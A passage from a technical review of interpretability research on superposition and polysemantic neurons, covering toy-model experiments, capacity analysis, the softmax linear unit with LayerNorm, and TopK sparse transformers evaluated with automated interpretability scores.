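| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to how often it occurs, while the loss from sharing is proportional to how often two features occur together, which falls with the square of that frequency. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 0.16, because sharing now risks errors in an important feature to represent a less important one. Elhage and colleagues compared these arrangements by calculation and in trained networks, and in both cases the best arrangement switched abruptly as they varied rarity and importance.

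A third arrangement gives both features the same weight, 1/√2, so each output is the average of x₁ and x₂. This grouping is ambiguous because the compressed vector doesn't distinguish one feature from the other. Its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for a dedicated dimension. Squared error produced the same kind of tie in the one-hot calculation. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath found such a "confused feature" regime, described in a comment on the original paper, in a version of the network without biases and with features that are both common and important. Without biases, a network that drops a feature can only output zero for it, so the mixed arrangement has a lower loss than a dedicated dimension.

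### From directions to neurons

The compressed vector in this first network has no activation function, so it has no privileged basis. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, making the vector h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five neurons. At each level of feature rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When features were present 4 percent of the time or less, each feature had its own pair of neurons, and every neuron belonged to several pairs.

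They point out a flaw in this design. The network doesn't need the extra ReLU, so training shifts the neurons into a range where they act linearly whenever possible. They therefore trained another network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons, a task that needs ReLU. All the neurons were monosemantic when each feature was present 30 percent of the time, a few were slightly mixed at 10 percent, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1 percent.

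The networks in between had both kinds of neuron. At 1 percent, many neurons represented a single feature, usually one of the more important ones, while others represented many unimportant features. Many neurons also had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would conclude that it has one meaning.

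All of these networks minimised squared error, so superposition can arise without cross-entropy. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss would not by itself prevent superposition.

The L1 penalty that removed superposition from the toy networks also raised their loss, though Elhage and colleagues do not say by how much. They describe the penalty as eliminating features below a certain level of importance. The penalty adds to the training objective whenever a represented feature is active, and representing an unimportant feature reduces the squared error by less than the penalty adds. The penalty is also larger for features that do not line up with neurons. The remaining neurons are easier to interpret partly because the network represents fewer features.

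### Capacity and the amount of sharing

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* gives a more exact account of which features share. It defines the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and one that the network ignores has a capacity of 0. Two features in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and the five in a pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so they behave like a budget.

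To find out how training should spend this budget, the paper uses a network that one can solve by hand. The target is a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network adds up the squares of its neurons' inputs, and it has fewer neurons than there are features. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is

(k − 1) Σ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

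apart from a constant that training can remove with a bias. These are again a term for representing features badly and a term for interference. Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from zero. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is present with probability p and normally distributed when present, its kurtosis is 3/p. Rare features thus increase the weight on representation while leaving the weight on interference the same.

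When k is 3 or less, the best solution gives the most important features a full dimension each and ignores the others. When k is above 3, features with an importance above some threshold t still get a full dimension each, those below 2t/(k − 1) get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. The value of t depends on the number of dimensions. For features present half the time, k is 6, and the importances of the features that share can differ by a factor of up to 2.5. For features present 1 percent of the time, k is 300 and the factor is about 150. So rarity greatly widens the range of features that should share, but a sufficiently important feature keeps its own dimension however rare it is.

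Shi and colleagues point out that capacity describes only the geometry of the directions, not how accurately a later layer can recover a feature or whether the network uses it. They also note that the threshold of 3 applies to this quadratic network with independent features. The arrangement of features also differs between toy networks. The quadratic network tends to put all its shared features into one large group, while the ReLU network forms small separate groups such as pairs and pentagons.

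*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how much superposition can reduce squared error. Its network is the first one above without biases and with an odd power, such as t³, in place of the output ReLU. With d dimensions and features present with probability p, the best network without superposition reduces the loss by an amount proportional to pd. With superposition and the cubic activation, the reduction grows as pd³ when features are rare enough, with p below about 1/d³. With ten dimensions, that is a hundred times larger, ignoring constant factors. The theorem requires at least d³ features and does not cover ReLU, but it shows that the advantage of superposition can increase with width.

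*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the ReLU network itself with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 present in each input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished the groups. As the width increased, more features joined the first group until it contained all of them. The width required for this grows roughly as E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of features present and n is the total number. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this expression is about 265, though the theory leaves a constant factor undetermined.

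Adding dimensions barely lowers the loss until the layer reaches a critical width, after which the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. At every width tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions, and the number of features per dimension was highest near the critical width. The network at first used extra dimensions to represent features it had not represented before, so a somewhat wider layer could have more features per dimension than a narrow one.

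For most inputs, a later layer can still tell features apart when the representation holds many more features than dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the same formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), can correctly identify which on-or-off features are present. With well-spread directions in d dimensions, it succeeds for nearly all random combinations of up to roughly d/log n features, where n is the total number of features. It is guaranteed to succeed for every combination only up to about √d features.

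### Equal losses with very different neurons

In the experiments described so far, polysemantic neurons lowered the loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reports networks in which such neurons made almost no difference to it. The data had 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, so a typical input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, so the network's input was already in superposition. The network had to recover the original values from those numbers, again under squared error. The researchers could choose the size of its single hidden layer, and usually gave it 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features.

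Each feature was switched on alone at full strength, and a neuron's score was its largest response divided by the sum of all its responses. For example, a neuron that responds with strength 1 to one feature and 0.25 to each of four others scores 0.5. A neuron counted as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999, a strict threshold.

Networks that differed only in their learning rate (the size of the training steps) reached practically the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, most neurons were polysemantic, and many responded to a large fraction of all the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. The other four had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999. In total, 513 of the layer's 1,024 neurons were monosemantic, so about half failed the test even though almost every feature had a monosemantic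 neuron.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Because 512 features share 64 dimensions, any feature that is present also produces weak signals for many others. A negative bias acts as a threshold that these weak signals don't reach, so the neuron fires only when its own feature is present.

Jermyn and colleagues then used this observation to produce monosemantic networks. They shifted all the biases down by 1 before training, which left every neuron silent. A silent ReLU neuron receives no gradient, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with losses similar to those of ordinary training. The final stage used the same objective as before, so the new starting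 point cannot have worked by penalising polysemantic neurons more heavily. An L1 penalty could produce similarly monosemantic neurons, but a strong penalty made the network worse at its task and a weak one left more neurons polysemantic.

They tentatively suspect that the clean and mixed solutions lie in separate basins, meaning that training cannot move from one to the other without first increasing the loss. Their evidence is that the neurons mostly stopped changing once the loss levelled off.

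Whether the losses are equal depends on the network's width. With 16 to 128 neurons, starting with negative biases made no visible difference to the loss. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did slightly better. The researchers tentatively suggest that monosemantic neurons suit this task when there are enough of them, and that polysemantic neurons compensate for a shortage. Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were more neurons than features. After that, it mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons.

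But width alone did not guarantee monosemantic neurons, since the networks trained at low learning rates were mostly polysemantic even with 1,024 neurons for 512 features. Wide layers also need more computation, which Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce by deleting connections at random and leaving the same ones out throughout training. Even modest weight sparsity of this kind raised the loss so much that a dense network did better with the same computation. The researchers call the attempt naive, and it does not rule out methods that choose the connections more carefully.

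Some polysemantic neurons remained even in the cleanest networks. Networks with 32, 64 and 128 input dimensions had 33, 65 and 130 neurons with positive biases, and all of these neurons responded to many features. Together they pass the whole input through almost linearly, which gives a rough estimate of every feature and adjusts the more precise estimates from the other neurons. Passing the input through takes about as many neurons as the input has dimensions, and each of these neurons responds to many features because each input dimension mixes many features. The researchers could not explain why the number of neurons was slightly higher than the number of dimensions. The layer had hundreds of neurons to spare, so a shortage of neurons did not cause this polysemanticity.

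Monosemantic neurons became less common as the features became more frequent, the opposite of the trend in Elhage and colleagues' experiments. Hardly any were left once a typical input contained 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions. The two results are compatible. Elhage and colleagues' networks had too few neurons, and sharing them added little to the loss when features were rare. Jermyn and colleagues' networks had enough neurons but a compressed input. When too many features are present, they are hard to tell apart in that input, and a neuron with a threshold cannot pick out its own feature. Both results depend on how often features interfere with each other, which happens in the shared neurons in Elhage and colleagues' networks and in the compressed input in Jermyn and colleagues' networks.

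In a second task, the network had to compute absolute values from the compressed input, and the more monosemantic networks had lower losses rather than equal ones. Yet training still often ended in more polysemantic solutions with higher losses. Negative starting biases were no longer enough to prevent this unless the biases also decayed slowly.

### Features that share a neuron by chance

Random starting weights can have the same effect. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a 2023 research report by Victor Lecomte and others, isolates this cause in a network with at least as many neurons as features. It resembles Elhage and colleagues' first network, but it has no biases, and the loss includes an L1 penalty on the activations. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Every feature could have its own neuron, but many do not get one. The process has four steps:

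1. The starting weights are random, so each feature begins with small weights to all the neurons, and one of these weights happens to be the largest.
2. Training to reconstruct the feature makes each of its weights grow in proportion to its current size, while the L1 penalty shrinks every weight at the same constant rate. Weights above a certain threshold therefore grow, and those below it shrink.
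3. As the feature's direction approaches length 1, the growth slows and the threshold rises. More weights fall below it, until only one neuron is left, usually the one that started with the largest weight.
4. If two features have the same winning neuron, the result depends on the signs of their weights. With the same sign, each feature activates the other's output, and this error pushes at least one of them off the neuron. With opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the error, and both features stay.

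In a network with m neurons, two given features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs differ half of the time. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/4m. The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 shared neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest, and the measured numbers matched it closely. The expected number would fall below one only with more than 16,000 neurons.

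Here, the loss is the same whether two features share a neuron or use separate ones. Features never occur together, so an opposite pair never interferes, and the L1 penalty is equal for both arrangements. The random initial weights therefore determine which one the network learns.

The L1 penalty gives the hidden layer a privileged basis and concentrates each feature on one neuron, as researchers hope it will. But it does this separately for each feature, so nothing prevents two features from ending up on the same neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later paper by Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, reports that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

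The shared neurons use positive activations for one feature and negative activations for the other, which limits how far this applies to language models. A ReLU neuron has no negative activations. Under Cammarata's way of counting, each shared neuron would be two poles with one meaning each. Later layers can also tell the two features apart by the sign, so the grouping is not ambiguous.

The other detail is that no two features are ever present in the same input. A commenter on the report predicted that sharing would become much rarer, and might disappear, if features sometimes occurred together. The authors agreed that this was worth testing but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The earlier calculation for two features suggests that giving them separate neurons would lower the loss only slightly. If each is present independently with probability p, sharing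 a neuron in opposite directions adds about p²/3 to the loss. For features present once in 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.0000003, which training might never correct.

Because chance causes this kind of sharing, fixing it may not require a different architecture. The paper suggests copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy ends up with one feature. Its authors had not tried this.

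### Neurons that specialise without a penalty

The more recent *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that itself encourages neurons to specialise. It trains networks with one layer of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters. Each input has 60 coordinates. In the first 25, the coordinate for the input's cluster is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The next 25 contain one relevant number for each cluster, and the last ten are irrelevant. For an input from cluster 7, the correct output is a particular curved function of the seventh number in the second group, and the other 24 numbers in that group have no effect. The network has to identify the cluster and apply the right function without any explicit information that clusters exist. The loss is squared error, with no activation penalty.

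A neuron counts as specialised if its weights lie almost entirely on the two coordinates that belong to one cluster. Its monosemanticity score is the share of its squared activation that comes from that cluster, when all clusters are equally common. A neuron that fires equally for every cluster has a score of 0.04. The table covers only active neurons, defined as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9 percent of the layer's total importance. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated activation functions, which multiply two different functions of the input. The last column is the product of the two percentages before it.

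| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised (% of active) | Mean score of specialised neurons | Score above 0.5 (% of specialised) | Specialised with score above 0.5 (% of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 0.65 | 66 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 78 | 0.44 | 46 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44 | 0.95 | 96 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58 | 0.67 | 72 | 41 |

Randomly reoriented weights produced almost no specialised neurons, so chance does not explain these numbers. Neurons also still specialised when the clusters no longer lined up with individual coordinates. Ordinary training on squared error can therefore produce many neurons with one main meaning, even without a sparsity rule.

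However, no network had a majority of active neurons that passed both tests, even with more than 160 neurons per cluster. A score above 0.5 is also a much weaker standard than the one Jermyn and colleagues used, since almost half of a neuron's activity could come from elsewhere. The GELU network shows how a neuron can have specialised weights but mixed firing. The relevant number for a cluster still varies when the input comes from another cluster, where it has no meaning. A neuron that takes this number as input can fire whenever the number is large, unless the cluster coordinate or the bias prevents it. ReGLU neurons are exactly zero when their gate is closed, which may be why their scores are so much higher.

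The clusters also make this task unusually favourable to neurons with a single meaning, because each input belongs to exactly one of 25 clusters and each cluster needs its own calculation. Text has far more features, and they overlap and often contribute to the same prediction.

### Separating loss, width and training path

These designs let us separate three causes that usually occur together, and the evidence is clearest for the training path. When Jermyn and colleagues changed only the learning rate, the loss stayed the same, but the neurons changed from mostly mixed to mostly clean. We therefore cannot conclude that the loss rewarded a neuron for having several meanings just because it has them. This also applies to the one-hot language models that Bricken and colleagues trained, where some of the mixed neurons may have come from unlucky starting weights.

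A layer with fewer neurons than features cannot give each feature its own neuron, however it is trained. A layer with more neurons than features can, but the results on low learning rates and chance collisions show that it may not. In Lecomte and colleagues' network, about a quarter of the neurons were still shared when there were as many neurons as features. A layer must be much wider than this before sharing disappears.

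The role of the loss is the least tested of the three. Every network here minimised squared error, with or without a penalty. The experiments show that superposition can reduce this error, and that in some tasks mixed and clean neurons give nearly the same error. They do not show whether cross-entropy would favour mixed neurons in those tasks.

Retraining a network from other random starting points could partly distinguish these causes. Features that share a neuron purely by chance should have different partners each time, whereas some of the same partners should return if the loss determines the grouping. Elhage and colleagues found that the data influence how features are grouped, since features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions, while those that often occur together tended to stay at right angles. Comparing partners across training runs is easy with planted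 features, but in a language model it would first require a reliable way to match features between two networks.

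## The softmax linear unit, an activation function meant to separate features

Before building their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues tried to reduce superposition in real language models by changing the architecture. *Softmax Linear Units*, from June 2022, reports the first large test of this approach, on models with up to 50 billion parameters. The researchers kept the usual cross-entropy objective and replaced the activation function in the MLP layers. This made more neurons easy to understand, but they suspected that it had also hidden other features in weak activations, where they were harder to find than before.

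### How the function works

Many transformers used an activation function called GeLU, which is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and GeLU treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the input to neuron i, meaning its weighted sum before the activation function. The softmax fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so a large fraction for one neuron leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues give three examples with four neurons, shown here with less rounding:

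- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02). The large inputs are four times the small ones, but the large outputs are 80 times the small ones.
- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which is almost unchanged.
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), a quarter of its original size.

Suppose two features produce input vectors of length 4, one (4, 0, 0, 0) and the other (2, 2, 2, 2). After SoLU, the first has length 3.79 and the second has length 1. The feature that uses one neuron keeps most of its strength, while the feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This should make it harder to use superposition, which relies on spreading features over combinations of neurons.

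But even if SoLU removed all superposition, it would do nothing to keep two features off the same neuron. If Korean text and academic citations both produce the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU preserves both equally well.

### How LayerNorm lets suppressed features return

In early experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. This would be expected if ordinary models rely on superposition, since weakening the spread-out features would leave a model with fewer features to use.

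Elhage and colleagues then added an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard normalisation step that subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The researchers hoped it would correct the size of the activations and make training easier. The extra LayerNorm removed almost all of the drop in performance. At every size from one layer to 64, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within 5 percent of its own size. Their losses, which ranged from 1.6 to 3, mostly differed by no more than 0.01. Results on seven benchmarks were also similar overall, although SoLU seemed to help with arithmetic and hurt on trivia questions.

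The trouble is that LayerNorm also undoes part of SoLU. Multiplying a vector by a positive constant multiplies its average and its standard deviation by the same constant, so the output of LayerNorm stays the same. The softmax denominator, Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), is one number shared by all the neurons on a given input. LayerNorm therefore cancels it:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x × exp(x))

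A model with the simpler function x × exp(x) in place of SoLU would make exactly the same predictions. The denominator only changes the activations between SoLU and LayerNorm, which happen to be the ones the researchers examined. The parts of the design that still affect the model are the steep curve of x × exp(x) and LayerNorm itself. (In the larger models, the softmax and the LayerNorm each acted on blocks of neurons instead of the whole layer, but the same cancellation happens within each block.)

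A small calculation shows how suppressed features can return. Suppose one feature uses only the first of four neurons, and another is spread over the third and fourth. The table leaves out LayerNorm's learned scale and shift.

| Features present | Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread-out feature | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
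| Both | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

After SoLU, the spread-out feature is about a seventh as strong as the single-neuron feature. LayerNorm then gives both vectors the same length, so the next layer receives them at equal strength. (A perfectly even pattern such as (1, 1, 1, 1) is an exception, because subtracting the average leaves only zeros.)

When both features are present, the spread-out one almost disappears. On its own, it produces a difference of 2 between the second and third neurons after LayerNorm, but this falls to about 0.03 when the single-neuron feature is also present. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that a SoLU layer has two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. If features are rare enough, many inputs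 will have no active aligned feature, so the second tier could still be useful.

### The blinded test

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, the researchers compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, and some of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, these judges spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern in about 20 passages on which it fired strongly, with the firing tokens highlighted. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as "phrases relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of its strongest firings.

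In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of the ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer models, 33 percent of the ordinary neurons and 42 percent of the SoLU neurons passed. With 60 neurons from each model, the standard error of each difference is about 9 percentage points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain a 25-point gap at four sizes, but it could explain the 9-point gap at 64 layers.

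Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank in the largest model. That model may represent more sophisticated ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise, which matches their impression from looking at its neurons. Or the effect of SoLU may change in very deep models. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a neuron can fail it by having either one subtle meaning or several meanings.

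The researchers also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons fell about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. LayerNorm may therefore account for some of the improvement, although 60 neurons are too few to tell how much. The researchers report no such count for models with SoLU but no LayerNorm, which would show how many neurons remain unclear when the model can't easily recover features spread across neurons.

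Another control would apply the softmax to the neuron inputs of a trained ordinary model, only to display its activations. The softmax denominator varies between inputs, so it can change which passages rank as a neuron's strongest activations. If ordinary neurons also looked clearer under this display, part of the measured benefit would come from how researchers viewed the neurons rather than from what the model had learned.

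One evaluator rated only about 20 percent of the ordinary neurons as interpretable, compared with about 40 percent for the other two, while all three gave that rating to about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons. In later conversations, the others concluded that this person had been less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations before evaluators see them, so a strict evaluator would have had fewer reasons to reject a neuron.

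Some of the evidence for clearer neurons doesn't depend on their strongest firings. In a one-layer model, researchers can calculate directly from the weights how a neuron changes the probability of each next token, apart from complications due to LayerNorm. One SoLU neuron seemed to fire on base64 text, and its weights raised the probability of random-looking mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words. In larger models, the researchers found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people. They had previously made very little progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any model, but they easily understood many neurons in that layer when the model used SoLU. They explored these neurons informally and did not systematically compare them with those in ordinary models.

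### Strong activations can mislead

Elhage and colleagues looked at passages across the whole range of a neuron's activation, before and after LayerNorm, to see whether LayerNorm was bringing other features back. For neurons that had seemed clear, they found many more unrelated passages after LayerNorm, especially where the neuron was only slightly active.

The researchers checked one neuron more carefully. It appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which. The team thought the effect was striking enough to be real, but a result from one neuron cannot show how common such neurons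 are.

The numbers in the table suggest that LayerNorm would have this effect because it rescales the layer's activations by a different amount for each input, enlarging them when they are small across the whole layer. Suppose the third neuron also has a feature of its own, which gives it an activation of 3.79 after SoLU. The spread-out feature activates the same neuron at 0.37, about a tenth as much, so it would appear far down any list of examples ranked by activation. After LayerNorm the two activations are 1.73 and 1, so the spread-out feature is more than half as strong.

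Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper about the measure used in the blinded test. They had hoped that neurons with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least when researchers try to optimise for clean strong activations. They concluded that the measure is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

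A neuron with one strong meaning and many weak ones, like some of those in the toy networks, can pass the test and still be highly polysemantic. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 100 tokens about music and at strength 1 on 10,000 tokens about other things. It passes because its 20 strongest examples all concern music, but 99 percent of its firings and 91 percent of its total activation are on the other tokens. Selecting architectures by their neurons' strongest activations could therefore favour neurons like this one over neurons with a single meaning.

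The problem extends beyond SoLU. Elhage and colleagues cite a warning by Bolukbasi and colleagues that a transformer's neurons can seem interpretable when researchers focus on the examples that activate them most strongly and test on narrow datasets. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts often activate the same neuron in the language model GPT-2 at different typical strengths, with limited overlap. For instance, a neuron might fire strongly for science and technology and less strongly for business, so a list of its strongest examples would show only science and technology.

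A unit that fires weakly on unrelated examples does not always have several important meanings. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined a learned feature that fires when the word "board" should come next because the same sequence appeared earlier in the text. The feature was very specific when it fired strongly but seemed to have many false positives when it fired weakly. Some of these were looser cases of the same pattern that the researchers' automatic test had missed. Most of the feature's total activation came from the intended pattern, and strong activations usually affect the model's predictions more than weak ones.

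That last argument is much weaker for a SoLU layer. The next layer receives the activations after LayerNorm, so an activation that looked negligible to the researchers may have a large effect on the prediction. Judging a SoLU neuron fairly requires examining its full range of activations after LayerNorm, or measuring how much the loss rises when its weak activations are removed.

### Clearer neurons or hidden features

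Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood many more features than before. They saw it as evidence that two networks can perform equally well while one is much easier to interpret, and as a reason to look for other architectures with this property. The results support a modest version of this claim. Something about the SoLU models made their neurons' strongest activations more coherent, and the one-layer example shows that at least some of these neurons also had understandable effects.

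The less optimistic interpretation is that training produced spread-out features despite the constraint. Performance fell when SoLU weakened these features and recovered when the researchers added a step that could restore them. They call this "circumstantial" evidence for superposition. If they are right, the clearer neurons gave a misleading picture of the layer, because someone looking only at the SoLU activations would miss many features that lower the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, similarly concludes that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition.

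These two interpretations are compatible, since some features could have moved onto single neurons while others remained spread out. It is unclear how much of the recovered performance came from the spread-out features, because LayerNorm has other benefits. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, an input of 4 to one neuron and 0 to all the others gives a SoLU output of only about 0.05, because the many zeros also add to the softmax denominator. Activations this small could make training difficult even if no feature were in superposition. Multiplying the SoLU outputs by a fixed constant instead of applying LayerNorm could separate the two effects, because it would correct the outputs' typical size without amplifying weak activation patterns more than strong ones. If performance then stayed low, that would strengthen the case that LayerNorm helps by letting features return to superposition.

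The final SoLU models had almost the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary models, so the loss barely favored either kind of network. A low loss therefore does not require neurons to be as hard to read as they are in an ordinary model. But the loss may still depend on how many features a network can use. The models with SoLU alone were trained on the same objective and did much worse, and if lost features caused this, cross-entropy rewards keeping them in some form.

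These results are not specific to cross-entropy. In the toy networks, squared error also rewarded superposition when features were rare, and every model in the SoLU study had the same loss function. The study also provides little evidence about Bricken and colleagues' later argument, which concerns one-hot layers, where superposition is impossible. SoLU discourages superposition without ruling it out, and the blinded test does not show whether an unclear neuron is part of a combination that later layers can decode or ambiguously represents several features. Removing the extra LayerNorm and examining the neurons that still had several meanings would have come closer to answering that question.

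*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) uses SoLU for a narrower purpose, to reduce interference between features in small image-recognition networks. It does not aim to remove interference completely, because it argues that this would lower performance to that of a linear network.

An obvious weakness of SoLU in language models is that it makes most activations small but not zero, so a later step can enlarge them again. A TopK rule prevents this because it sets the activations it removes to exactly zero.

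## Language models in which only a few neurons fire

In October 2026 Korznikov and colleagues published the Sparse Transformer, a small language model with a TopK rule in every MLP layer. They used one of its layers in the compression experiment described earlier. They trained the model on ordinary cross-entropy, so it is a good test of Bricken and colleagues' claim that sparse architectures are not enough to give neurons single meanings.

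### How the Sparse Transformer works

The model has five layers and keeps a vector of 256 numbers for each position in the text. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in contains the neurons' incoming weights, and V_out contains their outgoing weights. The output is a sum of at most K columns of V_out, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, so the other neurons add nothing to the residual stream.

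The researchers trained 35 versions, which differed in the number of neurons per layer and in K. Each layer had 256 times M neurons, where the width multiplier M ranged from 1 to 64, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Every version saw the same training data in the same order, about 4.9 billion tokens from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Most of the analysis concerns the model with M = 32 and K = 8. Each of its layers has 8,192 neurons, and only about 0.1 percent of them fire at any position.

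A TopK rule can leave many neurons permanently silent. A neuron outside the top K outputs zero and receives no gradient, so one that starts out weak may never improve. To counter this, the researchers gave new random weights every 1,000 steps to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. In the main model, 3.5 percent of neurons were still dead at the end, meaning they fired on fewer than one token in a million. With twice the width and the same K, 22.9 percent were dead, so doubling the number of neurons added only about 60 percent more working ones.

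This resampling is part of the training procedure, not the architecture or the objective. Jermyn and colleagues showed in toy networks that the training procedure alone can determine whether neurons have one meaning or several, so resampling may partly explain the results below. Korznikov and colleagues do not report a model trained without resampling.

### Trading width for sparsity

Across the 35 models, the validation loss roughly follows a simple formula:

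L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6 percent, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by about 1 percent. Going from K = 64 to K = 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel that increase, the width must grow by a factor r such that r^0.038 = 8^0.015, so r ≈ 2.3. Using the ends of the exponents' 95 percent confidence intervals, r ranges from 1.9 to 3.0.

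The factor of 2.3 understates the extra width that sparsity requires, because it compares one very sparse model with another. The unrestricted model that matched the main model's loss had M = 4, so K = 8 required eight times the width of an ordinary layer. It also required more computation, because the layer has to calculate all 8,192 incoming totals to find the eight largest. Even if it skips every inactive neuron's outgoing weights, it needs about four times as many multiplications as the ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons.

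The researchers fitted the formula to five-layer models with K of at least 8, so it may not hold for a one-hot layer.

### Measuring how clear the neurons are

Korznikov and colleagues compared 100 random neurons from each model with an automated test called AutoInterp. For each neuron, the language model GPT-4o-mini read passages on which the neuron fired most strongly and wrote a description of it. GPT-4o-mini then received 20 new passages, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it did not, and sorted them using only the description. The score is the average share it sorted correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

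| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's score is 43 percent higher than that of the dense model with equal loss, and its margin above the chance level of 0.5 is three and a half times as large. The comparison at equal width is the most useful for separating causes, because both models have 8,192 neurons per layer and were trained on the same stories. The difference of 0.2 between them therefore comes from the TopK rule. The rule also raises the loss at a given width, as Bricken and colleagues originally expected of sparse models.

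An average score of 0.866 could mean that about 73 percent of the neurons have perfect descriptions while the rest score no better than chance. It could also mean that every neuron has a description that fits about 73 percent of the sampled passages on which it fires. Some of the errors may be GPT-4o-mini's own.

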